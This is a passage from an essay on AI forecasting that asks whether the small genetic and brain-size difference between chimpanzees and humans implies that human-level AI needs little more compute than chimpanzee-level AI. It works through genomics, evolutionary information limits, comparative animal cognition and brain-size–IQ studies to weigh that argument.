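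Researchers have also put *SRGAP2C* into monkeys, whose brains are much more like ours than mouse brains are. *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* reports changes in how the animals' brains developed and their cortex was connected. The human gene produces a shortened version of an older protein, missing almost all of one of its main parts.

These findings concern cells and anatomy. More progenitors or more spines might help an animal learn, but only tests of learning and memory can show whether they do. The effect of one gene in another species also doesn't show how much that gene contributed to human evolution. *ARHGAP11B* appeared roughly three million years before the period of rapid brain growth, so it either needed later changes or was not enough on its own.

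A small change can also produce a new gene without duplication. *Evolution and cell-type specificity of human-specific genes preferentially expressed in progenitors of fetal neocortex* examines 15 human-specific genes active in the progenitors of the fetal cortex. Most arose by duplication. In one of the others, *FAM182B*, a single change from T to G removed a signal near the start of the gene that stops protein production. The human version can therefore code for a protein 152 amino acids long, although that doesn't establish what the protein does.

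Regulatory changes are harder to identify because there is no simple code linking their sequence to their effect. One way to find them is to look for DNA that has changed unusually fast in our lineage. UCSF's *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* (2025) describes a study of human accelerated regions, which have changed about ten times faster than the rate expected in other mammals. The researchers studied these regions' effects in neurons grown from human and chimpanzee cell lines. Unlike mouse experiments, this allows a direct comparison between the two species, but it can't test effects on behaviour.

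Using complete genomes, Yoo and colleagues found 3,268 regions that changed especially quickly on the human branch, up from 1,581 in earlier work with incomplete genomes. One lies in *ADCYAP1*, a gene that is less active in certain neurons of the human motor cortex than in the same neurons in macaques. Songbirds show a similar reduction in the neurons they use for learned song. This parallel makes the gene a good candidate for a role in speech, but it is a correlation. The method for finding fast-changing regions also doesn't show why they changed, and some may not be fixed differences between species. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans* adds genomes from several more people to the comparison, to separate fixed differences from ordinary human variation.

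Yoo and colleagues argue that their results challenge the view that subtle regulatory changes are the main source of differences among apes. They point to duplications, which can change the amount of a protein, create new genes and rearrange chromosomes at once. Their results weaken the case for King and Wilson's emphasis on regulation, although duplications and regulatory changes can work together. A small change of either kind can affect processes that operate throughout the developing cortex.

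### The difference as a list of edits

The genetic difference can be easier to interpret as an amount of information than as a percentage. A computer file could list every letter to change to turn a chimpanzee genome into a human one. For now, we ignore insertions and deletions and assume 35 million single-letter changes among 3.1 billion letters.

The file must record where each change goes. Giving a full position takes about 32 bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. But changes occur about once every 89 letters, so it is cheaper to record the distance from the previous one. If *n* is the number of letters and *p* is the fraction that differ, the shortest list of positions takes about

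*n* × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] bits

if the changes are scattered at random. With *p* at 0.0113, this comes to about 277 million bits, or 7.9 bits per change.

The file must also record the new letter. Since the old letter is excluded, there are three possibilities, so each change takes another log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. That adds 55 million bits, for a total of 332 million bits, or roughly 40 megabytes. The entire genome, at two bits per letter, takes about 775 megabytes.

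About half of these changes arose on the chimpanzee line, so they can't explain what humans gained. Most of the others, which arose on the human line, have no known function. Nobody knows exactly how many of them matter, so the last two rows of this table use an assumed share for illustration.

| Changes in the file | Number | Size of file |
|---|---|---|
| All single-letter differences | 35 million | 42 MB |
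| Changes on the human line | 17.5 million | 23 MB |
| 5% of the changes on the human line | 875,000 | 1.6 MB |
| 1% of the changes on the human line | 175,000 | 0.4 MB |

The file shrinks more slowly than the number of changes because rarer changes are further apart and take more bits to locate.

Writing out the 90 million letters of insertions and deletions in full would add about 22 megabytes to the file. But a duplication can be recorded in 12 bytes as an instruction to copy a stretch of DNA, with 32 bits each for the start, end and destination. *SRGAP2C* began with an edit of about this size, although its sequence has since changed further. A tiny edit can therefore affect neurons throughout the cortex, while megabytes of other edits may do nothing.

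### Worden's speed limit

We may be able to estimate the useful part of the difference without knowing which letters matter, by using a limit on how fast natural selection can add useful information to a species. Robert Worden derived an upper limit on this rate in 1995. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restated the limit and applied it to the human brain.

Worden measures information in observable traits, not in DNA, and calls this measure "genetic information in the phenotype". A species in which all members have blue eyes has one more bit of information about eye color than a species split evenly between blue and brown. This information can increase without any new mutation, when one existing variant replaces another.

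The limit comes from the number of offspring that fail to reproduce. If each pair has *N* offspring and the population stays the same size, only two of them, on average, can replace their parents. Selection can then add at most about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation, which is three bits with 16 offspring. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* to estimate the selection pressure on mammals at roughly one bit per generation. All the traits under selection share this total, so the brain gets only part of it.

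Worden estimates that animals have gone through about 100 million generations since brains first evolved. If brains gained a tenth of a bit of design information per generation, the most complex would now contain about ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. The human brain's rapid enlargement took about two million years, less than 1% of the time since brains first evolved. Worden concludes that the design information specific to human brains is at most a few per cent of the total, and that our brains mainly have more circuits of the same kinds.

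His figure of 10,000 generations for those two million years looks like a slip, since it would make each generation 200 years long. At 25 years per generation, there were about 80,000. This doesn't affect his conclusion, because even a full bit per generation would then add only 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, which is less than 1% of his estimate for the whole brain.

The physicist David MacKay raised a more serious objection in 1999, arguing that sexual reproduction allows much faster gains. In his model, a genome is *G* bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In each generation the population doubles and the less fit half dies. If the bits start at random, fitness has a standard deviation of √*G*/2, and removing the bottom half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or roughly 0.4√*G* good bits. For a genome of 100 million bits, that is about 4,000 per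 generation. Sex then shuffles the surviving genes into new combinations, which restores the variation that selection acts on.

Worden replied that fitness doesn't add up this way. A chain of chemical reactions fails if one of its enzymes fails, however good the others are, and a neural circuit needs many parts to fit together. This is a reasonable criticism of MacKay's model, but it doesn't show that Worden's limit is correct.

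Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived a more general bound that doesn't require the effects of genes to add up. In a population of *N* individuals (here *N* is no longer the number of offspring), the information gained per generation is at most

*k* × *N* × *C*

where *C* measures how much fitness varies and *k* is 2 when selection acts on both parents. The important difference is that the limit grows with population size. When selection on each variant is weak, it can make many outcomes slightly more likely at little cost. When selection is strong, much of the cost goes into making a variant spread faster than it would have anyway, and the gain can fall to one bit per unit of cost. Hledík and colleagues say that this is why earlier work, including Worden's, arrived at much stricter limits.

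The new bound hardly constrains how much the human brain's design could have changed. Worden himself uses a breeding population of about 10,000 for early *Homo sapiens*. If *C* were 0.1, an arbitrary but modest value, the bound would allow 2,000 bits per generation. Over 80,000 generations that is 160 million bits, or 20 megabytes, nearly as much as the full list of single-letter changes on the human line. The actual gain was probably far smaller than this maximum.

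Even if Worden's limit on new information is correct, his conclusion about circuits does not follow, because the limit does not bound changes in what the brain can do. A small amount of information can alter a rule that affects the whole brain, just as changing one number in a recipe can turn a soft loaf into a hard one. Worden also allows that selection can quickly recover a design that a species has stopped using. For example, if moles had switched off eye development but kept the genes for it, their descendants could regain eyes within a few generations.

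### What a short list of edits implies

Premise 2 supports the limited conclusion that human intelligence did not require building a brain from scratch, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their genes and most of the design of their brains. Anyone who thinks human intelligence depends on a large amount of entirely new machinery has to explain where the genome specifies that machinery.

The conclusion that human-level AI needs little more than chimpanzee-level AI goes much further. One problem is that a short genetic edit can be very hard to find. Worden considers the suggestion that a key ability behind grammar arose suddenly, in a single individual, within the last 200,000 years. If the ability took 24 bits of new design, there were about 17 million possibilities, and a population of about 8,000 had about a one in 2,000 chance of hitting the right one. Worden rejected the suggestion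 on these grounds. But if every birth is a fresh random attempt, 8,000 generations would produce about four successes.

If the ability needed a six-byte edit (48 bits) instead of a three-byte one, however, the chance over the same 8,000 generations would be about one in four million. Natural selection can avoid such odds when part of the edit is already useful, because it can build up the change in stages. We can't tell from the size of the finished edit whether there were useful stages on the way, so we can't tell how much search it took.

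The edits also depend on the design they modify. A software update may be only a few megabytes, but it won't work on a different program, even one that does the same job. Similarly, an AI might match a chimpanzee on some set of tests but have a completely different internal design. The changes that turned an ape brain into a human one would then have no counterpart in the AI. Its developers might find an equally short improvement, but human genetics is no reason to expect one.

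The genetic evidence also doesn't separate the effects of size from those of better organisation. Humans have both *ARHGAP11B*, which affects the cells that produce neurons, and *SRGAP2C*, which affects the connections between neurons and the pace at which they mature. Premise 2 therefore does little to support the claim that size alone made the difference, and it fits better with Yudkowsky's 2021 redesign argument.

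### The genomic bottleneck

A genome is far too small to list the connections in a brain. *Lost in translation* compares the roughly six billion bits in the human genome with a conservative estimate of 10¹⁴ bits for the brain's synapses, which is about 17,000 times more. That estimate allows only one bit per synapse. Identifying which of 86 billion neurons a synapse connects to would take about 36 bits, which would raise the ratio to about 600,000 to one.

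Neuroscientists call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Development overcomes it by following rules, such as connecting cells of type A to nearby cells of type B. A rule like this takes the same amount of DNA whether there are a thousand such cells or a billion, so a human brain can have three to four times as many synapses as a chimpanzee brain without needing a genome three to four times as long. Adding more of the same kind of circuit can require very little genetic change.

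Because of the bottleneck, the genome can't determine every detail of an adult brain, so the rest must come from chance events in development and from experience, including learning. But a compact genome can evidently produce circuits that work with little or no learning. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, point out that spiders can build webs and whales can swim soon after birth. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea.

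The most important genetic differences between chimpanzees and humans may be ones that affect how the brain learns. A mutation that keeps synapses adjustable for longer may take only a few bits to specify, but its effects depend on what the animal experiences during that extra time. It might help an animal with skilled teachers far more than one with nobody to learn from.

A genome is therefore more like the code that sets up and trains an artificial neural network than like the trained network. Code of the same length can specify a short training run or one a million times longer, so the small genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans is no evidence that a human-level system would need little training compute.

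## Whether ability rises with brain size

According to premise 4, the small physical difference between chimpanzees and humans caused the large difference in ability. If brain size alone was responsible, species with larger brains should generally be more capable, which researchers can check in other animals. Among closely related species, those with larger brains usually are more capable, and people with larger brains also score slightly higher on intelligence tests. But there are large exceptions, and neither pattern shows how much ability a brain gains when it triples in size.

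### How researchers compare species

Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, describes two old problems in predicting intelligence from brain size: how to measure the brain, and how to compare abilities between species. No single test suits a lemur, a crow and a bear. An animal can fail a test because it has no hands, fears the apparatus or doesn't want the reward. Researchers therefore combine many observations and hope that these causes of failure average out.

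In 2006, the psychologist Robert Deaner and his colleagues pooled laboratory experiments on primates. They used a statistical model in which each genus (a group of closely related species) has some level of general ability, and estimated the levels that best fitted the results. *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) reports that the resulting scale ranked genera consistently in over 80% of cases, with the great apes ahead of other nonhuman primates.

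In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues reviewed more than 4,000 articles and counted reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and the extraction of hidden food among 62 primate species in the wild. Species that scored high on one of these behaviours tended to score high on the others, and a single factor accounted for 65% of the variation in scores.

The two rankings agree fairly well. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) puts the correlation between them at 0.7, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues give 0.48. The lower figure may be the share of variation the two rankings have in common, since 0.7 squared is 0.49. If so, the sources don't conflict.

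Neither method gives a scale with equal units. Both show that apes outrank monkeys and monkeys outrank lemurs, but not which gap is larger. To predict the gain in ability from tripling brain size, we would need to know the sizes of the gaps as well as their order.

### Absolute size, relative size and neurons

Absolute brain size is the simplest predictor of ability, but elephants and whales have larger brains than people. Dividing by body mass doesn't solve the problem. As BuzzFeed News' *Does (Brain) Size Matter?* (2015) points out, a marmoset's brain makes up about 2.7% of its body mass and a human's only 2%, although marmosets are not thought to be especially bright monkeys.

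In the 1970s Harry Jerison introduced the encephalization quotient, or EQ, which is the mass of an animal's brain divided by the brain mass expected for a mammal of its size. One common formula for the expected mass takes the body mass in grams, raises it to the power of two-thirds and multiplies by 0.12. For a 70 kg person this gives about 204 grams, so a human brain of 1,500 grams has an EQ of about seven.

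EQ is based on the idea that a larger body needs more brain to run it, so only the excess is available for thinking. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander doubts this in *Neurons And Intelligence* (2019), noting that an elephant has the same number of limbs as a mouse and moves them on much the same principles.

EQ also gets some rankings wrong. A 3 kg capuchin monkey has an EQ of about 2.7 and a 120 kg gorilla about 1.7, but the gorilla is more capable. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* cites this mismatch as evidence against EQ. EQ can also rise with no change in the brain, if a lineage evolves a smaller body. *Why big brains?* cites evidence that the brain size of carnivores has lagged behind changes in their body size.

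*A farewell to EQ* proposes a smaller correction for body size, derived from primate species whose males and females differ greatly in weight. Within these species, brain mass rises with roughly the 0.27 power of body mass. Under this correction, an animal with twice the body mass would need only 21% more brain mass for the same cognitive ability, compared with 59% under EQ. The smaller correction also fits cognitive test results better than EQ's does.

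The choice of body-size correction has a modest effect on the chimpanzee comparison. If a human weighs 70 kg and a chimpanzee 45 kg, the 3.75-fold difference in brain mass becomes 3.3-fold with the smaller correction and 2.8-fold with the one used in the encephalization quotient (EQ).

The other leading candidate is the number of cortical neurons. Because larger primate brains also have more neurons, an apparent link between brain size and ability in primates may really be a link between neuron number and ability. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* makes this case and adds that densely packed neurons could explain why some small-brained birds do so well. But neuron counts exist for far fewer species than brain weights do, so the largest studies of ability had to use brain size.

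### Tests on primates, birds and carnivores

Deaner, Isler and colleagues tested how well eight measures of brain size predicted the primate scores from the 2006 analysis. According to Grand Valley State University, they were surprised to find that overall brain size and overall neocortex size predicted the scores well. They published the result in 2007 as *Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability*.

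It is hard to tell from this result whether ability rises with brain size or body size, because the two are closely linked. *Whatever you want*, a paper on inconsistent findings in primate brain research, reports that body size alone accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size between primates. In a 1999 experiment, Michael Beran and colleagues trained 116 primates from 12 genera to choose one object for a reward, then reversed the rule and measured how well the animals adjusted. The animals' performance had a correlation of 0.83 with skull capacity and 0.87 with body size.

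The answer can also depend on how researchers adjust statistically for body size. Deaner, Nunn and van Schaik (2000), in *Comparative Tests of Primate Cognition*, found that different methods of scaling brain structures gave different results about what had driven primate intelligence. Reviewers still disagree about the best measure. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* calls absolute brain size or neocortex ratio (the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain) consistently better than relative brain size, while *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* finds problems with both absolute size and EQ.

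In a study published in 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues gave the same two tests to 567 animals from 36 species, so they did not have to pool results from different kinds of experiments.

- In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. The experimenter then substitutes a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to an end again instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. Each animal had ten trials.
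- In the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly finds food under container A. The experimenter then moves the food to container B while the animal watches, and the animal has to search there. Each animal had one trial.

Absolute brain size was the best predictor of a species' score. Relative brain size did not significantly predict scores across all 36 species. It helped to predict them among primates alone, but less well than absolute size did. Social group size did not strongly predict scores.

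However, 23 of the 36 species were primates and only seven were birds. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws (*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, 2016). The table compares some results from the two studies.

| Species | Brain volume | Correct trials |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368 cm³ | 100% |
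| Raven | 14.5 cm³ | 100% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 cm³ | 97% |
| Capuchin monkey | 67 cm³ | 96% |
| Gorilla | 490 cm³ | 94% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 cm³ | 92% |
| Gray wolf | 127 cm³ | 77% |

A gorilla's brain is about 94 times the size of a jackdaw's, but the jackdaws did slightly better on the task. Among the ten bird species that the two studies tested, those with larger brains still tended to score better. Brain size therefore seems to be a better guide to performance among related animals than between distantly related ones. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports another small-brained species that does well on the task.

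Some animals may have failed for reasons unrelated to self-control. Kabadayi and colleagues found that four of MacLean's bird species improved over the ten trials, perhaps because they were learning about transparent surfaces. The crows and ravens that Kabadayi's team tested already had experience with such surfaces. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* suggests that the cylinder task may be a poor measure of self-control in parrots, which can wait a long time for a better reward in other experiments.

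The A-not-B results are weaker evidence still. Each animal had only one trial, which gives little information. A search under the third container, which never held food, counted as a failure of self-control even though the animal had formed no habit of looking there. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalysed the data and found that only monkeys and apes scored above chance. MacLean's group had found no significant relation between brain size and scores on this task among other mammals, although they did find one outside primates on the cylinder task.

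Researchers also disagree about what the tasks measure. Beran, in *The comparative science of "self-control"* (2015), praised the database but argued that the study gave no insight into the evolution of self-control, because an animal in these tasks doesn't have to give up a smaller reward for a larger one. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, reviewed 143 papers and concluded that the common tests often lack validity and reliability.

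Jackdaws did as well as apes on the cylinder task. Chimpanzees got every trial right, so humans could at best tie with chimpanzees, and the task can't measure whatever separates apes from people.

In 2016, Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues tested problem-solving in zoo animals from 39 carnivore species in nine families. Each animal had to work out how to unlatch a metal box, sized to suit it, to get the food inside. Relative brain size significantly predicted success, the opposite of the result for primates, although species with larger absolute brain volumes also tended to do better.

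The carnivore study found no link between success and living in groups, but averages over many families can hide differences within one. *Big Cat Coalitions* describes a similar experiment in which lions, which are social, did better than solitary leopards and tigers. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* found that both absolute and relative brain size were associated with better problem-solving among songbirds.

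### Adding neurons to one design

Even a strong correlation across species would not show what happens when a brain of one design gets larger, because species with larger brains may also differ in other ways. Cars with bigger engines, for example, lap a track faster partly because they usually have better brakes and tyres, so fitting a bigger engine to a cheap car might not improve its lap time as much.

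Species with large brains also tend to have larger bodies, live longer and grow up more slowly. If natural selection favoured intelligence in a lineage, it may have enlarged the brain and improved its wiring over the same period. A correlation between brain size and ability would then include the effect of the better wiring.

Shared ancestry makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If ten species descend from a large-brained, capable ancestor, all ten may have inherited both traits, so they are not ten independent cases. Some newer studies correct for this by taking the species' family tree into account.

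Brain size and ability have also changed at different rates. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues cite an analysis in which general ability changed by about 0.15 standard deviations per million years across primates, while the rate for brain volume was close to zero. If size alone determined ability, the two should have changed together. But errors in measuring ability can look like rapid evolution, and counts of published anecdotes contain far more error than skull measurements. The difference in rates is therefore only mild evidence against the size-alone form of premise 4.

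The data on nonhuman animals include no primate brain larger than a gorilla's. Several curves can fit the data for monkeys and apes but differ widely at human brain size.

### Elephants and pilot whales

An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a human, and a human has roughly three times as many as a chimpanzee. If total neurons determined ability, elephants should be as far ahead of us as we are ahead of chimpanzees.

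The usual reply is that almost all of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum. The elephant's cortex has only about five billion, compared with 16 billion in the human cortex and 7.4 billion in the chimpanzee's. One reason to count the two kinds of neuron separately is that, according to AI Impacts, neurons in the cerebrum use about ten times as much energy as those in the cerebellum. But the cerebellum also contributes to thinking in humans, so leaving its neurons out entirely may be a mistake.

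Anyone who excludes the cerebellum for elephants must also exclude it for primates, which reduces the human advantage in neuron count over the chimpanzee from about 3.1-fold to 2.2-fold. The physical difference then looks even smaller, but cortical neurons, rather than the whole brain, must explain the difference in ability.

Cortical neurons run into trouble with pilot whales. By one count these whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, or 2.3 times the human figure, which is again about the same as the human advantage over chimpanzees. There are at least three ways to explain this:

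- The count may be wrong. Estimates for large brains extrapolate from small samples, and human counts already vary by a factor of two.
- The whale's neurons may work together less effectively. Alexander quotes a review by Dicke and Roth, who argue that whales and elephants have a thin cortex, widely spaced neurons and nerve fibres that conduct slowly.
- Pilot whales may be more intelligent than they seem. They have no hands, and nobody has found a fair way to compare their thinking with ours.

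Dicke and Roth's measure of "information processing capacity" combines the number of cortical neurons, their packing density, the distance between them and the speed of their signals. Humans rank first on this measure, followed by the great apes. The factors are plausible, because a signal that travels twice as far at half the speed takes four times as long. But with so few well-studied species, a combination of four factors can fit the expected ranking fairly easily. If spacing and speed matter this much, the ratio of neuron numbers does not fully measure the difference in processing capacity between humans and chimpanzees.

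### Crows, parrots and a survey of animal behaviour

Some birds are exceptions in the other direction, because they are more capable than their brain size would suggest. Neuron density explains part of this. According to *Neurons And Intelligence*, elephants have about 7,000 neurons per milligram of brain tissue, humans 25,000 and birds up to 200,000. The rook, a member of the crow family, has 1.5 billion neurons, about as many as an owl monkey.

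Counting neurons doesn't completely remove the mismatch. A chimpanzee has 7.4 billion neurons in its cortex alone, about five times as many as a rook has in its whole brain. Ravens and chimpanzees probably score equally on the cylinder task partly because it is easy for both.

AI Impacts tried a more direct comparison, between birds and primates. Birds and mammals have evolved separately for more than 300 million years, and their forebrains look very different. Most of the mammalian cortex has six layers, while the neurons in the corresponding part of a bird's brain form clusters. If birds and primates with the same number of neurons were equally capable, that would suggest that at least two arrangements of neurons work about equally well.

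The researchers chose four animals:

| | Bird | Primate |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons | Blue and yellow macaw, 3.1 billion | Squirrel monkey, 3.2 billion |
| Fewer neurons | Grey parrot, 1.6 billion | Owl monkey, 1.5 billion |

They searched the literature for accounts of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild, excluding experiments and training by humans. They then wrote summaries that hid, where possible, whether the animal was a bird or a primate. 104 online workers rated the summaries for "cognitive complexity" in four areas: tool use, navigation and shelter, social life, and care of young. They analyzed only the ratings from the 77 workers who showed they had understood the instructions.

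When the researchers weighted the four categories by how much evidence of intelligence the raters thought each one gave, the two animals with more neurons scored higher. Neither birds nor primates did better overall, though birds did slightly better on social life and primates did better on navigation.

The larger-brained animals led almost entirely because of tool use. They scored about 3.7 points higher on it on average, because the search had found no wild tool use in owl monkeys or grey parrots. Averaging the published differences under the other headings, the larger-brained animals led by about half a point on social life but trailed by about half a point on navigation and a third of a point on care of young. Grey parrots do use tools in captivity, so the gap in tool use may partly reflect how little researchers have observed them in the wild.

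AI Impacts calls the results "suggestive–if inconclusive", which seems right. People's ratings of one another's intelligence correlate with test scores at about 0.3 to 0.6, but nobody has checked whether similar ratings work for unfamiliar animals. The survey weakly supports the idea that neuron number matters more than the broad layout of the forebrain, but it doesn't show that bird and primate wiring are equally good at the level of thought that separates humans from chimpanzees.

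### Christiano's ladder

In a podcast interview, Paul Christiano illustrated the effect of more compute with a sequence of animals that runs from insects to small fish, lizards, rats, crows, primates and finally humans. He put each step at roughly a tenfold increase in compute.

Neuron counts give a rough check. In this table a frog takes the place of the small fish and lizards.

| Animal | Neurons | Increase over previous row |
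|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 1 million | |
| Frog | 16 million | 16 times |
| Rat | 200 million | 13 times |
| Rook | 1.5 billion | 7.5 times |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 19 times |
| Human | 86 billion | 3.1 times |

Humans have 86,000 times as many neurons as honeybees. Over Christiano's six steps, that averages about a 6.6-fold increase per step, which is close enough for a rule of thumb. But neuron count is only a proxy for compute, since a bee's neurons and a human's may have very different numbers of synapses.

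The order is less secure than the average, and it looks neat partly because it leaves out animals that don't fit. A chimpanzee has about 19 times as many neurons as a crow, but a squirrel monkey has only twice as many, and an owl monkey has no more than a crow. Giraffes have about a tenth as many neurons as humans, which would rank them above capuchin monkeys. Elephants have three times as many as humans, which would rank them above us.

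The step from chimpanzee to human is only about half a rung. If every rung brought the same gain, humans would exceed chimpanzees by about half as much as crows exceed rats. Most people would say the human gain was much larger, at least in what the species has achieved. Either ability rises faster near the top, or much of the human gain came from something other than the number of neurons.

The choice of step matters for forecasts because it determines how much extra compute a gain in intelligence is expected to need. Someone who treats the chimpanzee-human step as typical will expect a tenfold increase in running compute to bring about two such steps, while on Christiano's ladder it brings about one. The chimpanzee comparison uses the step with the most impressive result for the smallest increase in neurons, so there is a good chance that it makes gains in intelligence seem to need less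 compute than they usually do.

Over a very wide range of neuron counts, animals with more neurons tend to behave more flexibly, though there are many exceptions. But evolution was also changing the design of brains over hundreds of millions of years, so this pattern doesn't show that an engineer could get the same gains just by enlarging one system.

### Brain size and IQ among people

People are much more alike in design than different species are, so comparing people with each other removes some of these problems. They can also take the same tests.

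Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*, combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. Brain volume is therefore associated with about 6% of the variation in scores (0.24 squared). They also found signs that researchers had tended not to report weak results, which made earlier estimates too high. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, found a correlation of 0.19 in more than 13,000 British adults, after adjusting for height, social background and other factors.

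These correlations could arise without larger brains causing higher scores. A well-fed child, for example, might grow a larger brain and also get a better education. Comparing siblings helps, because they usually share a home and their parents' circumstances. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.18 within families, based on about a thousand people and corrected for measurement error. Family background therefore can't explain all of the relation. But an illness or a difficult birth can affect both a sibling's brain size and their test scores, so the comparison doesn't prove that a larger brain itself raises scores.

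### Extrapolating to a brain three times larger

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson starts from the estimate that a 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points. He extrapolates that tripling brain size would add about 60 points, and takes this as a sign that the last part of the progress to human-level AI might require less than a threefold increase in model size.

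IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, meaning that about two-thirds of people score within 15 points of the average. If brain volume has a standard deviation of about 10%, a brain 10% larger than average goes with 15 × *r* extra points on average, where *r* is the correlation between brain volume and IQ. His figure of five points therefore corresponds to an *r* of 0.33, which is higher than the large studies found.

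The second step is to choose a curve relating ability to brain size. If each successive 10% enlargement adds five points, a threefold enlargement takes log 3 / log 1.1 ≈ 11.5 such steps and adds 58 points, which Davidson evidently rounds to 60. If ability instead rises in a straight line with volume, a 200% enlargement adds 20 times as much as a 10% enlargement, or 100 points. If the first 10% enlargement adds five points and each later one adds a tenth less than the one before, the total is only 35 points.

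| Correlation | Gain from a brain 10% larger | Shrinking gains | Equal gains | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 5 points | 35 | 58 | 100 |
| 0.24 | 3.6 points | 25 | 42 | 72 |
| 0.19 | 2.9 points | 20 | 33 | 57 |

The last three columns give estimates of the total gain from a threefold enlargement, ranging from 20 to 100 points. We can't determine from the human data which curve is right, because the three curves are almost indistinguishable over a 10 or 20% range of brain size.

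A brain three times the average volume would be 20 standard deviations above the mean. Nearly everyone is within three or four, so we have no observations near that size. A tripled brain might have longer and slower connections, or need changes in blood supply and development that never matter within the normal range. Even within that range, a larger brain may not have proportionally more neurons.

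IQ scores also lose their meaning so far from the average. They show where a person stands in a population, and about one person in 30,000 would score 160 or higher. There is no agreed way to say how much more such a person can do than someone who scores 100, or what a score of 200 would mean.

The extrapolation can be checked only by applying it to smaller brains. On Davidson's figures, a brain one-third the human size, about the size of a chimpanzee's, would lower the average score from 100 to about 42. Most people who score around 42 can talk and learn a good deal from conversation, but no chimpanzee can do this at anything like their level. The relationship between brain size and scores among people therefore predicts a smaller gap than the one between the species, so something besides size probably contributed to it.

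If these numbers are right, they also count against the overshoot claim. A gain of 42 points would raise the average person to a level that about one person in 400 already reaches, and a gain of 60 points would still leave them within the known human range. Either gain would transform a society if everyone had it, but both are much smaller than the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

Davidson's point about training data applies here too. People with larger brains don't get longer childhoods, so AI might gain more from size than people do. He also acknowledges that both the IQ evidence and the chimpanzee comparison treat intelligence as a single dimension. An AI may be far better than humans at some tasks and far worse at others, in which case no multiple of its size would correspond to a fixed number of IQ points.

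### Variation from harmful mutations

Forecasters sometimes also use differences among people to argue that an AI that reached the level of an ordinary person would soon pass the best. Human brains differ much less from one another than from the brains of other species, yet some people are far better than others at mathematics or chess. This can seem to show that small changes easily produce large gains.

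Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argues that differences in ability between people show little about how hard it is to design something better. Every generation brings new mutations, most of which do nothing or do harm. Natural selection takes time to remove the harmful ones, so people will differ in ability because some carry more genetic damage than others.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose each child has an average of one new harmful mutation that affects the brain, and selection removes 1% of all such mutations in each generation. The average number per person stops rising at 100, when selection removes mutations as fast as new ones appear. By chance, the number would vary between people with a standard deviation of about ten. If each mutation lowers IQ by 1.5 points, the standard deviation of scores is 15 points, the same as on a real IQ scale.

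This calculation doesn't depend on how hard the brain was to design. The spread would be 15 points whether evolution took a thousand generations or a hundred million to find the design. Removing a fault from a working brain also doesn't show how to improve a brain that has no faults.

The correlation between brain size and IQ may overstate how much enlarging a healthy brain would raise IQ. Some mutations may both shrink the brain and impair it in other ways. If so, people with larger brains score higher partly because they carry fewer of these mutations.

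Harmful mutations may explain only part of the variation in human ability, since upbringing matters and many common gene variants have small effects that are not clearly damage. Grace's argument also doesn't establish how wide the human range is compared with the gap between chimpanzees and people. If the human range is wide, an AI improving at a steady rate might take years to progress from weak human performance to strong human performance. Grace found that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best.

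## Whether the difference is size or design

If size alone caused the gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans, a chimpanzee with a brain three times as large would think like a human. If redesign caused most of the gap, that chimpanzee would probably be cleverer than other chimpanzees but still far from human.

"Design" here means how the parts of the brain connect, the properties of its individual cells, and the timing of its development. We can't separate the effects of design and size by comparing living species, because humans differ from chimpanzees in both.

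| | Brain of about 400 cm³ | Brain of about 1,400 cm³ |
|---|---|---|
| Ape design | Chimpanzee | No known animal |
| Human design | Possibly *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct relative | Modern human |

### Design changes that come with size

A larger brain can't be an exact enlargement of a smaller one. If each neuron stayed connected to the same fraction of the others, doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the number of connections, and the brain would soon consist mostly of wiring.

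Larger primate brains avoid this by being more locally connected. Herculano-Houzel reports in *In the Light of Evolution* that the number of cortical neurons with fibres in the white matter, the long-distance wiring beneath the cortex, rises only as the 0.841 power of the total number of cortical neurons, and the average length of those fibres as the 0.242 power. The human cortex has about 2.2 times as many neurons as the chimpanzee's, so by these rules the share of neurons with long-distance fibres should be about 12% smaller in humans, and the fibres about 21% longer.

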